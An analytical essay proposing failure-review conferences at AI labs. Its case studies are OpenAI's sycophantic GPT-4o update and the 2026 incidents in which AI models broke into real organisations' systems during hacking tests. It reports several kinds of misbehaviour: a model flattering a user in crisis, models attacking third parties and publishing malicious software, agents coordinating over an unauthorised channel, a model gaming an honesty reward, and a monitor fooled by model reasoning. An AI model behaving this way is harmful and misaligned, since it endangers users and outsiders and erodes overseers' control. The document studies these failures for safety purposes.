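OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Other replies were more worrying. Georgetown Law describes one in which ChatGPT congratulated a user on speaking the truth after the user reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls.

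By Sunday the company could see the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short first statement, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In its longer account, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and acknowledged that the testers had been "hinting at something important".

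The rollback did not remove the problem entirely. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known as GG, which it described as more balanced. Yet Altman had written that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included GG. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Returning to GG was a second launch decision, made under pressure, and a case review that ended with the rollback would miss it.

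It is hard to say how much harm the April update did. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases show how serious the problem is, but they span a much longer period than the few days HH was in use, so they don't show how much harm this update caused.

### Judgment and missing tools

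Several things contributed to the launch, and a better tool would have fixed only some of them.

| Contributing cause | Mainly a failure of |
|---|---|
| No launch evaluation measured sycophancy | Tools |
| The A/B tests showed what users liked, with little detail on whether the model was flattering them | Tools |
| Worries about a model's personality did not formally block a launch | Procedure |
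| Training gave too much weight to answers that users had liked | Judgment |
| OpenAI let good user ratings outweigh the testers' warning, although flattery could have produced those ratings | Judgment |
| OpenAI launched before anyone had turned the warning into a test | Judgment |

The categories overlap. OpenAI lacked a sycophancy evaluation partly because people had earlier decided other work was more urgent, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that such an evaluation was already in development. A better evaluation might have prevented this launch without improving anyone's judgment, but decision-makers will again learn of the next unexpected fault through someone's unease.

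The Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". It explained that the assistant exists to help users, not flatter them, and that someone who asks for criticism should get a firm sounding board. The expert testers knew these rules well. More teaching of the rules would probably have added little, because the mistake was in how OpenAI weighed a qualitative warning against good metrics. Similarly, the on-call doctor did not ask whether the normal blood pressure and the dry drain would look the same if the patient were bleeding.

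A discussion of this case should end with the lesson that, before using a good result to dismiss a warning, developers should ask whether the result would have been just as good if the warning were right. A lecturer could state this lesson in less time. The case shows that having a rule was not enough to prevent the mistake, but it cannot show that discussing earlier cases would have prevented it. It is also unclear who approved the update, and therefore whether that person knew the rule or the details of the testers' concerns.

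### Criticism and later changes

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) found the company's first statement thin but compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage. Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. Georgetown Law was more critical, pointing out that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them. It also asked what score a model needed for release, and how the company had told users that their conversations might have raised safety concerns.

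Georgetown Law connects the launch to wider changes at OpenAI, including the departure of many safety researchers and a reported cut in the time and resources for safety testing. These changes may have mattered, but Georgetown Law offers no direct evidence that they affected this decision. The evidence of commercial pressure is stronger. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team, and HH did well on it. In its account, OpenAI lists usage patterns among the things A/B tests measure, but does not discuss whether the wish for more usage influenced the launch. The people involved would need to address that question in a review meeting.

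OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, test some models with volunteers before launch, and announce even subtle updates. It did not promise to stop training models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

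OpenAI does seem to have evaluations for sycophancy. *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report from PCWPlus, gives OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Stanford psychiatrists who worked with the advocacy group Common Sense Media to compare the two models also found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. These results about the model do not show whether OpenAI now delays a launch when its testers are uneasy, which is the change that would matter most for safety judgment.

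The pressure to please users continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Sycophancy has also persisted elsewhere. Willison quotes a 2026 analysis in which Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of its model's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Some ChatGPT users still complain of flattery, although TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes an attempt to provoke it that left the reporter with a different impression. None of these reports, however, describes another launch in which a company overrode its own testers.

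### Hindsight and outcome bias

Most people who read about the soggy cereal café will feel, partly because they know how the update turned out, that OpenAI should obviously have listened to its testers.

The classic experiments on hindsight bias date from 1975 and are reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper. Fischhoff gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, each with four possible outcomes. Some students did not learn the outcome, while others read a final sentence saying that one of the four had really happened, which was often false. All of them then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

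One group of students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Across all the events, learning an outcome made it seem 10.8 percentage points more likely on average. Learning the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won thought it more relevant that the officers had learned caution after early defeats. For the same reason, the testers' remark probably looks more important now than it did among all the other comments on HH.

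Fischhoff then told other students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. The effect was still 9.2 points, not significantly smaller. It was 8.7 points when students had to guess how people who did not know the outcome had answered. A chair who only asks the audience to judge the doctor by what the doctor knew should therefore not expect much to change.

Attempts to replicate the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect size of 0.60, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), repeated the experiment with 431 Brazilians and found an effect of only 0.12. Many studies using other methods have also found hindsight bias, so its existence is not in much doubt, but its size clearly varies.

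The evidence on outcome bias is closer to what happens at a conference. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthetists did not know the purpose of the study. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was made temporary. The difference between versions was significant for 15 of the 21 cases.

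Believing that a decision should not be judged by its outcome only partly protects people from judging it that way. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) described a man who has a heart operation that kills 8% of patients, and told 692 people that it had either succeeded or failed. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the doctor's decision to operate 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Even those who said the outcome should not affect their rating rated the decision lower after a failure, with an effect size of 0.64. OpenAI similarly had a rule against sycophancy but did not manage to apply it.

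### Withholding the outcome

The obvious remedy is to stop the story at the decision, as with the bleeding patient. Each participant privately writes down what they would do, why, and how likely they think a bad result is, and the group discusses the options before hearing what happened. Participants can still change their minds, but their written answers make it hard to persuade themselves that they knew the outcome all along.

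Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them to reconstruct how things looked at the time "might help".

The best available test of withholding the outcome is a Dutch study, *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024), in which 191 emergency doctors and general practitioners received written cases. Doctors were randomly told that the patient had done well, that the patient had done badly, or nothing about the result. The table shows how many doctors rated the care as adequate in three of the cases. In a fourth, where the care was excellent, the outcome made no difference.

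| Case (quality of care, as defined in advance) | Good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma (below average) | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 24% | 8% | 5% |

When the doctors weren't told the outcome, 84% approved of the good care and 8% approved of the poor care. Learning of a bad outcome roughly halved approval of the good care, so withholding the outcome would protect a doctor who had decided sensibly but been unlucky. In the chest pain case, the good outcome misled doctors, and three times as many accepted the poor care. A company that reviews only its failed launches will miss those that were just as careless but turned out well.

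In this study, individual doctors read short cases online. Withholding the outcome led to different and probably fairer ratings, but the study does not show that people who discuss cases this way make better decisions afterwards. Researchers do not appear to have tested the method at an actual conference. Some scientific reviewers have tried a similar idea. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) announced a pilot in which a psychology journal's reviewers would first judge a study without seeing its results, but it contains no data on whether this worked.

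The method also has practical problems. Participants in a failure review will guess that the case ended badly unless the organisers sometimes include one that ended well. Most people at AI companies already know what happened to GPT-4o in April 2025, so the case is better for explaining the method than for practising it. A lab would need to practise on less famous decisions of its own.

The presenter also knows how the case ended and may choose facts to fit that outcome. Someone who knows that HH was sycophantic will naturally mention the testers who felt that something was off, and may leave out a dozen other complaints that came to nothing. The audience then gets a much clearer warning than the decision-makers did. Showing the original test results and all the testers' comments in the order they arrived would make the exercise slower but considerably more honest.

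## The cybersecurity test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies found that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic published a diagnosis of its own incidents a week after it began looking for them, and withdrew part of that diagnosis six weeks later. Unlike OpenAI, which had misread its evidence before a GPT-4o launch, Anthropic made its mistake during the review itself. It published enough detail for outsiders to follow how it corrected the mistake.

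Before releasing a model, developers test its hacking ability to learn how dangerous it could be. In a typical test, called a capture-the-flag exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a private network to retrieve hidden information, the "flag". Testers switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking to see what the model can do without them. The exercise is therefore safe only if the model cannot reach anyone else's systems.

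### The search and the missed incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

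*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. The company began the search on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By Friday it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified the affected organisations on Monday and published its report on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed the intrusions.

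Irregular, an outside contractor, built the tests in all three incidents. The prompts told Anthropic's Claude models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An unreleased research model lost contact with its assigned target, searched for it and broke into an unrelated organisation's system.

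To save time in its internal review, Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant runs, but the agent missed a set that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while gathering records for an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The runs included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine.

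Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including records of training and of many tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. On 9 September, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that this wider search had found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding them again is a useful but rough check on the method, because a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

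### The change of diagnosis

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and an alignment failure is a fault in the model's own conduct. Anthropic reached this view because it had told the models they were in a simulation, and in their written reasoning the models mostly treated what they found as part of one. They seemed to have attacked real systems by mistake, so the main remedy was to seal the test networks and monitor them better.

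The July report already contained some of the evidence against this diagnosis. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, but had then reasoned its way back to believing the internet was simulated. Anthropic also observed that a human participant going to the same lengths would probably have realised that this was no longer just a test. It called the behaviour less than ideal but kept its diagnosis.

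By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic was blaming both its operational security and the models. The September assessment was firmer, attributing the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and partly to recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had made overly strong claims about what Claude believed, based only on what Claude had said.

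In July, Opus 4.7 looked worst because it was the only model that had continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. In September, however, Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which had earlier looked merely mistaken because it repeatedly said that everything was simulated.

### Re-running the models with altered evidence

Anthropic's researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. They showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to be real, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly labelled it as real only 1% of the time during the incident. The model was able to recognise evidence of a real system, but interpreted that evidence differently once it was pursuing a plan.

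The researchers also re-ran parts of the incidents. They cut a transcript at a chosen point, changed the evidence the model saw, let it continue, and repeated this many times. If the models had attacked real systems only because they thought the systems were simulated, stronger evidence that the systems were real should have made them stop.

| Model | Change to the evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
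| Mythos 5 | More signs that the internet was real | Acted outside the test environment in about 45% of re-runs, with or without the signs |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, though 22% of re-runs looked for a simulated alternative |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was a long-established business | Accessed the target in 67% of re-runs, compared with 69% without the record |
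| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | Accessed the target in 23%, nearly always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator prohibiting access | Never accessed the target |

The result for Mythos 5 is the hardest to reconcile with the July diagnosis. With the extra signs, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of re-runs, up from about 11%, yet it went ahead about as often as before. Opus 4.7, by contrast, had already identified the company as real but assumed it had permission, and it mostly stopped when the evidence contradicted that assumption. A single explanation for all three incidents had hidden this difference.

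The re-runs also made the research model's behaviour less reassuring. The model had stopped unprompted when it recognised a real company. In July, Anthropic thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, although it warned against concluding much from three incidents. When researchers restarted the model at that same moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might still have stopped later, and if each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent. In July, it had probably treated a lucky ending as a sign of good judgment, which is a form of outcome bias.

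Re-runs also have weaknesses. The model starts from a transcript that may already contain harmful actions, which may encourage it to continue. In longer re-runs, another AI model invented the replies from outside systems, and AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic also used tools meant to translate a model's internal activity into words. The output weakly suggested that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic considered this inconclusive, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. The main finding, that stronger evidence it was attacking real systems did not make Mythos 5 stop, holds regardless of what the model believed.

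### Settling on the first plausible cause

The cause that Anthropic identified in July was real, and the company still thinks the incidents would not have happened on properly sealed networks. Its mistake was to treat that cause, which was fairly easy to fix, as nearly the whole explanation. The on-call doctor made a similar mistake with the bleeding patient. The patient really was in pain, and pain can explain a fast pulse, so the doctor stopped looking for other causes.

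A proposed cause can be tested against a case where it was absent. Five days after the July report, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed such a case from its own tests of Mythos 5. The model had gone beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately enabled internet access, which was their standard practice at the time. An accidental connection therefore could not explain the model's behaviour.

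Reviewers should also be careful with explanations from whoever is under review. One of Anthropic's automated monitors failed much as the company's staff had. When the company tested the monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A human reviewer could list the model's actions before reading its reasoning.

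Anthropic described its July review as consistent with a blameless postmortem culture. Looking for causes in the system makes it easier for staff to be candid, but a model doesn't need that protection. The habit of looking there may have made it seem natural to stop at a configuration error. Anthropic also sells models, so it has a commercial reason to prefer a fault in the test network to a fault in the model. Both influences are plausible, but there is no direct evidence that either affected the diagnosis.

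The September diagnosis may also need revision. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning and suspects that changes in training explain why its newer models do better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness that they are being tested. The improvement would be much less reassuring if it came from test awareness.

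### Decisions for a conference to discuss

A conference would concentrate on what people decided, starting with Anthropic's trust in the contractor's setup. Neither company knew that the networks were open, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding between them. Anthropic later admitted relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration itself. A major security effort that spring had strengthened Anthropic's own systems but missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so live monitoring could have given someone time to intervene, but Anthropic generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, emphasises that one partner built all four evaluations. The group could discuss how much a client should check when it hires a specialist. Anthropic now asks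 its partners to verify that a network is isolated before every evaluation.

The prompts, a less obvious subject for review, did not specify which systems were in scope. They told the model that it had no internet access, which was a false claim about the environment rather than an instruction. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead. In July the company thought that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet, but the re-runs make this less certain. A reminder about scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of re-runs when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An instruction in Opus 4.7's opening prompt would have been more than 1,800 actions old by the time the model found the real company. However, the model would have read it before forming a plan, which may matter more.

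Anthropic's pre-release tests also lacked a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. The company has since built a simulated one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use because the program running the test is designed to provoke bad behaviour.

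The missing test seems obvious in hindsight, so it is fairer for the group to ask what Anthropic could have learned from the warnings it already had. It had published milder examples of both faults, including one in which a model searched for users' credentials without being asked. Someone might have proposed a harder test then, but a developer sees many mild faults and cannot build a test for each.

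The choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release is the closest parallel to the GPT-4o launch. Anthropic had trained one version with a few early exercises designed to teach the model to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. It had trained another without them, because staff doubted the exercises' quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

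Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. In a later experiment, a version of the model trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for Mythos 5. But that version had a broader set of exercises than the one Anthropic rejected, so the experiment can't show that releasing the rejected version would have prevented the incident. As with GPT-4o, the decision-makers had clear evidence that people liked a model but only weak evidence of a problem.

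Finally, the group could discuss how quickly to publish. Anthropic attributed its overconfident claims partly to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. Early disclosure let other companies start checking their own tests for the same fault. The affected organisations needed a prompt warning and the facts, but Anthropic could provide both without first settling what the models believed. The July report's main facts mostly held up, but its interpretation did not. A company could publish the facts within days, label its explanation of the cause as provisional, and say what evidence would change it. Legal duties to report incidents may set part of the timetable.

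Haste was not the only source of error. The September report took much longer, but Anthropic still had to correct two details the next day, including the number of outside systems the research model had entered.

### METR's independent investigation

By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR to investigate all four incidents. METR would see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and could interview employees, who had permission to share confidential information. The wider range of transcripts matters because a reviewer who sees only those a company has selected cannot tell what the company's search missed. The initial term was eight weeks, extendable by mutual agreement, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

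Searches in December 2026 turned up no published results from this investigation. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November, though Anthropic and METR may have extended the agreement. Until METR reports, the revised diagnosis rests mainly on Anthropic's own analysis.

METR's other work on Anthropic is easy to confuse with the incident investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. In October, the company announced a broader arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports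 that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

The terms for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, were better for readers. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether any finding depended significantly on it. A company may have good reasons to keep technical details secret, and this kind of rule at least prevents it from hiding an important omission. When Anthropic announced the incident investigation, it described the terms for access and time but did not explain who could redact the findings.

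OpenAI also let outside investigators examine the Hugging Face incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at the company. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes agents that coordinated the intrusion through an unauthorised shared message board. The inquiry covered events between 26 June and 13 July, a much narrower scope than the one Anthropic promised METR.

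### Searches at other companies

In its July report, Anthropic encouraged other AI companies to review their own tests. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during testing. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). METR also scanned its own evaluations and said at the end of August that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

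It is unclear whether Anthropic's call prompted any of these searches. The confirmations came after the call, but OpenAI's earlier disclosure could have prompted the searches instead, as could a warning from a contractor or an affected company.

The link between OpenAI's disclosure and Anthropic's search is much better documented, because Anthropic named the disclosure as its reason and began searching two days later. By contrast, deaths at other hospitals had no significant effect on the Massachusetts heart surgeons' results. One possible reason is that OpenAI's disclosure gave other companies a specific question to check in their own records. Anthropic's search is a change in behaviour at another company (Kirkpatrick level 3), but it is a single case and involved a search rather than a discussion.

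Anthropic was slower to apply the lesson to its own models. Its July report listed several differences between its incidents and OpenAI's. One was that OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment, while Claude had used a connection that was already open. That difference was real, but citing it made the circumstances look more important than Claude's conduct. This fits attribution theory, which KC and colleagues used to explain why surgeons may learn little from their own failures.

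## How a failure conference at an AI lab could run

AI labs already review their failures, mostly with the blameless postmortem that software companies use after an outage. The standard guide is *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter by the Google engineers who run the company's online services. Google's teams decide in advance which events call for a postmortem, such as lost data, a long outage, or a fault that the monitoring missed. Anyone with a stake in an event can also ask for one. The postmortem records what happened, the damage, the causes and the repairs needed. Senior engineers check the draft, and the team shares it widely and adds it to a collection of past incidents. Google credits the practice with reducing outages but gives no figures.

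The labs' public accounts of their failures follow this model. Constellation Research and Willison both thought OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update read like an outage report. When a deployment mistake exposed the source code of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in 2026, the tool's creator, Boris Cherny, publicly blamed a manual step that the team should have automated and did not blame the engineer, according to ExplainThis' *How Should Software Engineers Conduct Incident Reviews?*.

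OpenAI has described its internal procedures in more detail since its models broke into Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) mentions an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The company is strengthening the plan with clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's technical report on the incident concentrates on technical lessons and leaves the company's handling of alignment incidents to a separate review.

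Searches in December 2026 found no AI lab that holds a regular teaching conference on its own failures, and no published proposal for one. The searches were not exhaustive, and labs may hold such meetings without disclosing them. The nearest proposal, by Mui and colleagues, is for hospitals that use AI tools.

### What postmortems leave out

The people who handled an incident usually write its postmortem, so they do most of the thinking, and colleagues who read it learn the answer without making the decision themselves. Google's guidance also tells writers to assume that everyone "did the right thing with the information they had". That assumption encourages candour, but it rules out the important question of whether OpenAI gave its testers' warning enough weight when it launched GPT-4o.

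A physician writing for KevinMD (2014) made a similar complaint, saying that half of one hospital conference was about a theory of how errors slip through layers of safeguards, although some of the errors under discussion were mistakes in thinking. This is one doctor's opinion, but the difficulty is real. A group can discuss judgment without accusing anybody by asking what each person in the room would have done.

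Postmortem templates can also steer writers toward the wrong cause. *The Postmortem Template With No Row for the Model's Inference* (2026), an engineer's blog post, says that most templates were designed for ordinary software, where the cause is faulty code or a wrong setting. When an AI agent makes a bad plan, the writers have nowhere to record it, so they put down a missing guardrail or unclear documentation, fix that, and later see the same kind of incident again. Anthropic's July 2026 report made much the same mistake by attributing its models' intrusions mainly to the test setup. Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, similarly observe that traditional incident response focuses on what broke, and ask what to do about a major outage in which no single component failed.

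Engineers may object that postmortems already teach people as well as repair systems, and at Google this is partly true. Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* describes reading clubs that discuss old postmortems and a weekly role-play called the Wheel of Misfortune. A leader prepares a scenario, often from a real outage, and has two engineers respond to it for 30 to 60 minutes. They say what they would check or change, and the leader tells them what they would see. The leader can pick an outage that newer staff missed and older staff have forgotten, which avoids the problem of hindsight. One engineer at Google Cloud attended these sessions every week while preparing for a first shift as the main responder.

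The Wheel of Misfortune role-play is the closest precedent for a conference at an AI lab, but it starts with an alert, so participants already know that something is wrong and that they have to act. Nobody at OpenAI received an alert before the GPT-4o launch, and the hard part was recognising that the testers' unease called for a decision. A lab that already runs these role-plays could extend them to training and launch decisions instead of starting a separate meeting.

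### Choosing the cases

A lab would mostly need its own cases, because public databases seldom record the decisions made inside a company. The editors of the AI Incident Database have invited companies to add accounts of incidents, but *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that only 5.8% of new incidents had received a response since that effort began.

Anthropic's August 2026 account of its safety work shows what internal cases might look like. Several concern training environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about faulty environments as false positives, so the faults stayed in training longer. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing.

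Two of Anthropic's other decisions look better. In February 2026, its staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier version, discarding three days of training. In April, it paused all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents, although nobody can be sure.

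A conference should include decisions like these and false alarms, in which someone delayed a launch over a concern that came to nothing. If every case ends badly, participants will learn always to vote to stop, which takes no more judgment than always going ahead. *How incidents can teach us about what's already working well*, a blog post on software reliability, adds that even a failure can show how people normally keep a system working. Google has honoured good decisions too, as in 2014, when staff at a company-wide meeting applauded an engineer who had reversed a faulty release so quickly that the outage lasted only four minutes.

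The lab should write down in advance which events the organisers must consider. A reasonable list would be:

- a near miss, such as an agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed
- a launch that went ahead over a tester's recorded objection
- a safety test that staff skipped or cut short
- a reward that a model learned to game
- a training run or release that the lab reversed

Staff should also be able to suggest cases, because automated monitoring misses many problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The organisers could also add a few randomly chosen launches and dismissed warnings, to include careless decisions that happened to turn out well.

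### The design and its basis

The best source of detailed advice is *Evolving from Morbidity and Mortality to a Case-based Error Reduction Conference*, a 2020 review for emergency doctors by Chathampally, Cooper and colleagues. They graded each of their 14 recommendations from A, for consistent randomised trials or reviews of them, to D, for expert opinion or badly inconsistent studies. None got an A, four got a B, and five got a D based on expert opinion. The grading counts surveys as evidence, so even a B may be weak evidence that these conferences change what doctors do.

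The table applies this advice, and the research on conferences and after-action reviews, to an AI lab. "Evidence" means studies support the choice in some setting, and "borrowed" means hospitals or software companies do it. No one has tested any of these choices at an AI lab.

| Choice | Proposal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The same order each time, with the original evidence on slides | Evidence |
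| Decision | Everyone writes down a choice before hearing the outcome | Evidence that it makes ratings of a decision fairer; conjecture that it improves later decisions |
| Cases | A list of triggers and staff suggestions | Borrowed |
| Random cases | A few launches and dismissed warnings each year | Conjecture |
| Good decisions and false alarms | About a third of cases | Some evidence for mixing successes and failures; the share is conjecture |
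| Selection | Four people from different teams, using a standard method | Evidence for group review; the number is conjecture |
| Presenter | Someone who did not make the decision | Conjecture |
| Audience | 20 to 30 people from training, testing, security and product teams, including someone who approves launches | Borrowed; the number is conjecture |
| Frequency | 60 minutes, ten times a year | Borrowed |
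| Moderator | A trained colleague who does not manage the people involved | Borrowed; evidence on facilitators is mixed |
| Actions | At most three, each with an owner, a deadline and a later check | Evidence that departments which record decisions complete more improvements; the limit is conjecture |

Who should present is the most debatable choice, as it is in hospitals. At Google, the people who wrote a postmortem often lead the discussion or attend as guests of honour. An outside presenter has less to defend, but should interview the people who made the decision soon after the event, while they still remember what they were thinking. The presenter should also let them correct the draft. Chathampally and colleagues recommend early interviews for the same reason. They also favour keeping people anonymous, but this will often be impossible in a lab where everyone knows who ran a project.

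Someone who approves launches should attend, because the exercise is of limited use if none of the participants make real launch decisions. But senior people can discourage others from speaking, which is another reason for participants to write their answers before the discussion starts.

The organisers should take only cases that staff have already investigated. François and colleagues estimate that a thorough investigation takes 35 hours, which is too long for a conference. If the group notices a cause that the investigators missed, it can send the case back to them. The group should record the actions it agrees on in the system that engineers already use to track faults, because actions left in meeting minutes are easier to forget. Each session should open by reviewing progress on earlier actions, including whether completed changes had any effect.

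### One session, minute by minute

This example uses a decision OpenAI made before the Hugging Face intrusion, but OpenAI is not known to have held such a session. Its public account leaves out who made the decision and exactly what they knew, so a presenter would have to fill those gaps from internal records.

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | The moderator reports on earlier actions and reminds everyone that the discussion will play no part in performance reviews. |
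| 5–14 | The presenter describes the situation on 5 July 2026. Heavy activity by AI agents has knocked out an internal service that supplies software packages. Security staff have blocked a known route to greater access, removed exposed passwords and keys, and plan to rebuild the service. The slides show the original alerts and messages, including ones that proved irrelevant. |
| 14–18 | Participants privately write down whether they would restart the hacking tests once the service is back, their main reason, and the probability that agents will get around the restrictions again within a week. |
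| 18–28 | The moderator shows the spread of answers without names, and asks for arguments, starting with the less popular choice. |
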